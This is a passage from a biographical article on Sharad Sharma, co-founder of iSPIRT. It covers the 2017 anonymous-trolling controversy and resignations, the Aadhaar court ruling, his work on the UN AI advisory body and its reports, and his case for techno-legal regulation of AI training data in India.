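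Sharma apologised on Twitter on 23 May. He admitted that he had judged badly and had "condoned tweets with uncivil comments". He also wrote that "anonymity seemed easier than propriety" and that, tired by personal events and by attacks on iSPIRT's reputation, "I slipped". Nilekani replied, "Bravo, Sharad!" Peermohamed, in *iSPIRT co-founder admits trolling anti-aadhaar activists*, took the apology as an admission that Sharma had used anonymous accounts himself. Jayadevan (2017), in *Indian software product think tank founder Sharad Sharma apologises*, pointed out that Sharma had not said he operated either of the two accounts.

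### The committee and the resignations

iSPIRT appointed a committee of six to investigate, and it finished on 28 May, only five days after the apology. It disbanded Sudham, called for a new governing council and barred Sharma from speaking publicly for iSPIRT for four months, according to The News Minute's *After iSpirt cofounder admits to trolling, members start leaving the organization*. The committee published no report of its own. The public learned of its decisions from a statement by the man it had investigated.

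In that statement, *The End Doesn't Justify The Means*, Sharma admitted that he had "condoned uncivil behavior by some anonymous handles over a period of ten days." He then went further, writing of "having danced with such tactics myself for ten days in May". He called uncivil anonymous comments "loathsome and abhorrent" and promised never to engage in or condone them again. In it he named no account and neither repeated nor withdrew his denial of 17 May.

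Jonnalagadda had given evidence to the committee. In a blog post quoted by Inc42, he wrote that he had heard nothing back officially, and he objected that Sharma still would not admit to running at least two of the accounts. In the Indian Express in June, Jonnalagadda (2017) treated Sharma's control of them as established. The phone number test and the reported slip make the allegation plausible, and Sharma's phrase "danced with such tactics myself" suggests he was more than a bystander. But Sharma's published admissions do not include running the accounts, and without a committee report there is no independent finding on who ran Confident_India.

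Several members thought the punishment too light. Business Standard's *iSPIRT sees dissent rising after Sharad Sharma's lax treatment* reported departures over the handling of the affair, and Pallav Nadhani of FusionCharts confirmed that he had quit. According to The News Minute, the Times of India also listed Naveen Tewari of InMobi, a member of the first Governing Council, and Paras Chopra of the software company Wingify. An unnamed person told the Times of India that Sharma had seemed to be "dictating what the committee should do" at the meeting on 28 May.

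Some members also used the dispute over the trolling to complain that India Stack had pushed aside iSPIRT's original work for software product companies. Nadhani wrote in his resignation email that he no longer identified with iSPIRT's direction or style of leadership, though he told Inc42 he would still help from the sidelines. Jay Pullur, who sat on the Governing Council, wanted to split India Stack and the product movement into separate initiatives within iSPIRT.

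The losses were embarrassing but small compared with the 200 or more volunteers Nadhani counted, and work on the platform continued. iSPIRT launched DEPA in August 2017, during Sharma's four months of silence. Nilekani and another volunteer, Siddharth Shetty, gave the presentation.

### The Supreme Court's judgment

The legal challenge to Aadhaar ended on 26 September 2018, when the Supreme Court found the scheme constitutional. The court let the government require Aadhaar for benefits it paid for, but restricted private companies' use of the authentication system. This restriction mattered to businesses such as Reliance Jio, India's largest telecoms operator, which according to Parsheera had relied heavily on Aadhaar checks to sign up customers quickly when it launched in 2016. The ruling also threatened the first step of Rajni's loan.

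Parliament loosened the restriction in 2019, amending the law so that banks, mutual funds and telecoms companies could keep using Aadhaar checks with customers who volunteered for them. In 2020 the government issued rules that allowed voluntary checks for wider purposes, including innovation. Civil society groups argue that these changes violate the court's judgment. How free Rajni is to refuse a bank's Aadhaar check depends on whether the bank will accept any other proof of identity.

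## Adviser on digital infrastructure and AI, 2023 onwards

When Sharma joined the UN advisory body in October 2023, he already held four advisory posts, according to his United Nations biography. He was a member of the National Startup Advisory Council, which advises the Indian government on policy for young companies, and of a technology committee at the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the stock market regulator. He chaired an expert committee on asset tokenization for the International Financial Services Centres Authority, which regulates India's zones for international finance. Tokenization means recording the ownership of an asset, such as a bond or a building, as a digital token that people can trade. He also chaired the task force on digital public infrastructure in Think20, a network of think tanks that prepares ideas for the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency India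 held in 2023.

His biographies give little more than the titles of these posts, omitting what the T20 task force recommended and what Sharma proposed on any of the four bodies. The posts are good evidence of his standing with officials, but they don't show that he contributed to a particular rule or policy.

In slides for UNCTAD from about the same time, Sharma described DPI as the third wave of public infrastructure. He said roads, ports and railways had lowered the cost of moving goods, telephone networks had lowered the cost of communicating, and India Stack was now doing the same for digital transactions. He called the newer networks for credit, health and commerce "not yet proven", but was more confident that the approach prevents authoritarianism, a danger that critics see in Aadhaar itself. He also included AI training data among the things DPI should carry, and his later statements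 on AI build on that idea.

### The UN advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the advisory body in New York on 26 October 2023, three years after the UN first proposed it. According to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he opened with a story about an app that had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he doesn't speak.

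*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN advisory body's final report, reprints its terms of reference. Guterres wanted a report on options for the international governance of AI by the end of 2023 and a second report by the end of August 2024. The second could include plans for a new international agency. The body could only advise, and donors, rather than the UN's regular budget, paid for its small secretariat.

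The UN advisory body had 38 members and a member secretary, who is included in the usual figure of 39. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Other members came from AI companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits the large datasets used to train AI.

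Sharma, like all members of the UN advisory body, served in a personal capacity and did not represent India. UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres chose the members from nominations by member states and from a public call that allowed self-nominations, as eTrade for all's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* shows. Some Indian coverage nevertheless made Sharma sound like a national delegate. ThePrint's *UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres launches advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a news agency report, said he would "bring the Indian perspective" to the subject, which may fairly describe his outlook. No seat was reserved for India, and The Tribune's *Eminent technology experts from India named to new AI advisory body* counted three members from the country: Sharma, the AI researcher Nazneen Rajani and Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador who was the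 UN's technology envoy.

### The interim and final reports

In their interim report of December 2023, the members identified a "global governance deficit" and set out five principles. AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside data governance, bring governments and other groups into one network, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members described functions international bodies might perform and left the choice of institutions for later. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* called the programme "a heavy lift for the UN", whose key institutions were short of money. It also noted that Western powers had historically objected to demands to share resources with poorer countries.

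The members then held 18 sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. They published the final report in September 2024.

Much of it concerns who gets to make the rules. The members examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined all of the initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Artigas and Manyika (2024) repeated these figures in an article for the general public and noted that most of the excluded countries were in the Global South.

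Four of the seven recommendations were about knowledge and coordination: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The other three were about helping countries that lack the means to develop or use AI.

One of these was a network of training centres affiliated with the UN. The centres would teach public officials how to govern AI and would lend computing power, data and trainers to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems.

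The members also wanted a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments and companies could contribute money, computing time, models and datasets. According to the report, developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. A footnote describes this as a rough indicator, because most of those machines are poorly suited to advanced AI. The members did not promise poorer countries access to the most powerful computers, which even rich countries and companies struggled to get.

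The third was a global framework for AI training data. It would set common definitions and standards for recording where data came from, without creating new legal rights. It would also encourage data trusts, marketplaces for anonymised data and model agreements for sharing data across borders. The members suggested these agreements might take the form of "techno-legal protocols".

Sharma often uses the term "techno-legal", including in his UNCTAD slides, and the wording of this passage fits his views. That is some evidence that he influenced it, but not enough to name him as its author. The report does not credit recommendations to individual members. It represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

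The body decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being. It suggested that governments might reconsider if developers came close to building uncontrollable systems, or if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to their owners.

### What the UN did next

The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts and had to deliver its first report before the dialogue in July 2026, according to Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*. In NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, two people who had been involved in the advisory body defended the dialogue shortly before it took place. They admitted that UN processes are slow, but argued that the dialogue's main advantage is that every country has a seat, which no club of powerful states or companies could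 match.

These recommendations were relatively cheap to carry out because they mainly required experts and meetings. A global fund depends on large contributions from governments and companies, and Tech Policy Press expected Western powers to resist that kind of commitment.

### Sharma's case for AI built on Indian data

In a February 2025 France 24 interview, *If we play AI right, it'll lift many Indians out of poverty*, Sharma called India "data rich even before it's economically rich". Developers had trained existing AI models on public data available to everyone, but he expected the next generation to learn from health, education and financial records. He argued that India's digital systems would make such records usable on a scale no other country could match. He thought this could bring better health care, better teaching and loans for small businesses that banks could not serve.

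He had made a similar case in iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4*, a post he wrote with three other volunteers. They listed six things an AI industry needs: data, helpful regulation, talent, computing power, capital and a large market. They wrote that India excelled in all six, but later conceded that capital and computing power were "clearly not our strong points". They argued that capital follows opportunity, but gave less of an answer on computing power. This matters because a hospital's records are of little use for AI if nobody nearby can afford to train a model on them. Another iSPIRT post argues that a small amount of relevant local data can greatly reduce the computing needed, which would help at least with specialised models.

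In the abstract of *Digital Public Goods and the AI Economy*, a Mittal Institute talk at Harvard, Sharma says that so much Indian data sits unused because Indian courts enforce contracts too slowly. A hospital that shares records under a contract has little protection if the other side breaks it. He therefore wants technology to supplement the law by making contracts difficult to break, an approach he calls techno-legal regulation. On France 24, he compared it to shaping clay on a potter's wheel, with public policy as one hand and public technology as the other.

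DEPA for Training, an extension of iSPIRT's data-sharing design, applies this idea to AI. Kapil Vaswani, another volunteer, introduced it with the example of several banks that want to train a fraud detector together. The banks and the developer record the terms in a digital contract. Training then takes place in a "confidential clean room", a computing environment whose hardware protection hides the banks' records from the developer. Differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise, limits how much any one customer's record can affect the finished model.

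Sharma also has political reasons for wanting India to have its own AI technology. He told France 24 that China and the United States would like AI to be a source of state power, and that if they succeeded, India and France would both need "strategic autonomy" to avoid becoming client states. He preferred a future in which AI spread to thousands of developers. By contrast, Nandan Nilekani, iSPIRT's mentor, urged India to become the world's "use-case capital" and leave large language models to the global technology companies, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). The two views are compatible as long as foreign companies keep supplying the models, but Sharma worries about what happens if they stop.

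When asked, Sharma said that AI kept him up at night, mainly because he worried about children. India had 23 million births in the previous year, and he feared that without safety measures, AI pornography, gambling and gaming could produce a "lost generation". He accepted that AI could destroy jobs in India's large services sector, though it might also help people fulfil their potential. He thought nobody could stop AI models from spreading, because anyone can copy a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a USB stick.

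The title of Synapse's February 2024 conversation with him, *Anyone monetising data is evil. Even if they pretend not to be*, sounds like a rejection of the data trade. That is difficult to reconcile with the Harvard abstract, in which he looked forward to a working Indian market in datasets. He may have meant only companies that profit from people's personal data without giving them any control over it.

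### Official interest and objections

The Indian government has taken up the techno-legal idea. Before the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, held a roundtable on the subject with iSPIRT and a research centre at IIT Madras. New Kerala reported that Sood called for building legal principles into AI systems. AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno-legal path for responsible AI governance* names one iSPIRT participant, Hari Subramanian, a volunteer who also runs an AI company. In 2026 the IT ministry published a draft handbook on DEPA for AI training. It was still collecting comments on the design, so Sharma's prediction at Harvard that India would have a functioning dataset market "in the coming months" was too optimistic.

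Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who supports techno-legal regulation and has written a book on it, raised an early objection in January 2025. He was responding to a government report on AI rather than to Sharma. In *The Report on AI Regulation*, published in Mint, he opposed a proposal to use DEPA's electronic consent records to trace who was responsible when AI caused harm. The companies that manage consent cannot see the data passing through their systems and cannot give every participant a permanent identity. Matthan thought that changing this would damage the privacy the system was built to protect.

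iSPIRT volunteers replied in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* that September and in later posts. They argued that India does not have enough judges and auditors to police AI by law alone. They proposed a separate log, the AI Chain, to record who did what with which model or dataset without storing the content. But iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain* also says that the log can't show whether an AI system's output is true, fair or safe, and that people who stay outside the system can ignore its rules.

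These limits seriously weaken Sharma's position. If anyone can carry a model away on a USB stick, as he says, the people most likely to misuse it have every reason to stay outside his system. The harms to children he fears come from finished products such as gambling apps, and a clean room for training data does not prevent them. His approach is more convincing as a way for banks or hospitals to share data safely than as a general method of regulating AI.

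Sharma told France 24 that India's system was handling 120 million electronic consents a year and would reach 600 million in 2025, and he stressed that people could revoke them. Revocation works for a bank statement but not for a trained model, because nobody can reliably remove one person's influence without retraining it, as iSPIRT volunteers acknowledge in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* and related posts.

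The volunteers wrote this in answer to critics of the draft handbook and concluded that consent alone is the wrong safeguard for AI training. They cited a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask each patient for consent. Of the patients who agreed, 6.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of the others, so the registry missed many of the sickest people. This is a good argument for technical protection. It also means that Sharma's promise of control over personal data is much weaker once the data is used to train AI.

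### Current roles

Sharma remains best known as co-founder of iSPIRT. A biography on MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's website in May 2026 also lists him as a member of the National Startup Advisory Council and SEBI's technology committee. It still describes him as chair of the T20 task force on DPI, but India's G20 presidency ended in 2023, so this detail probably comes from an older biography. It does not mention the asset tokenization committee.
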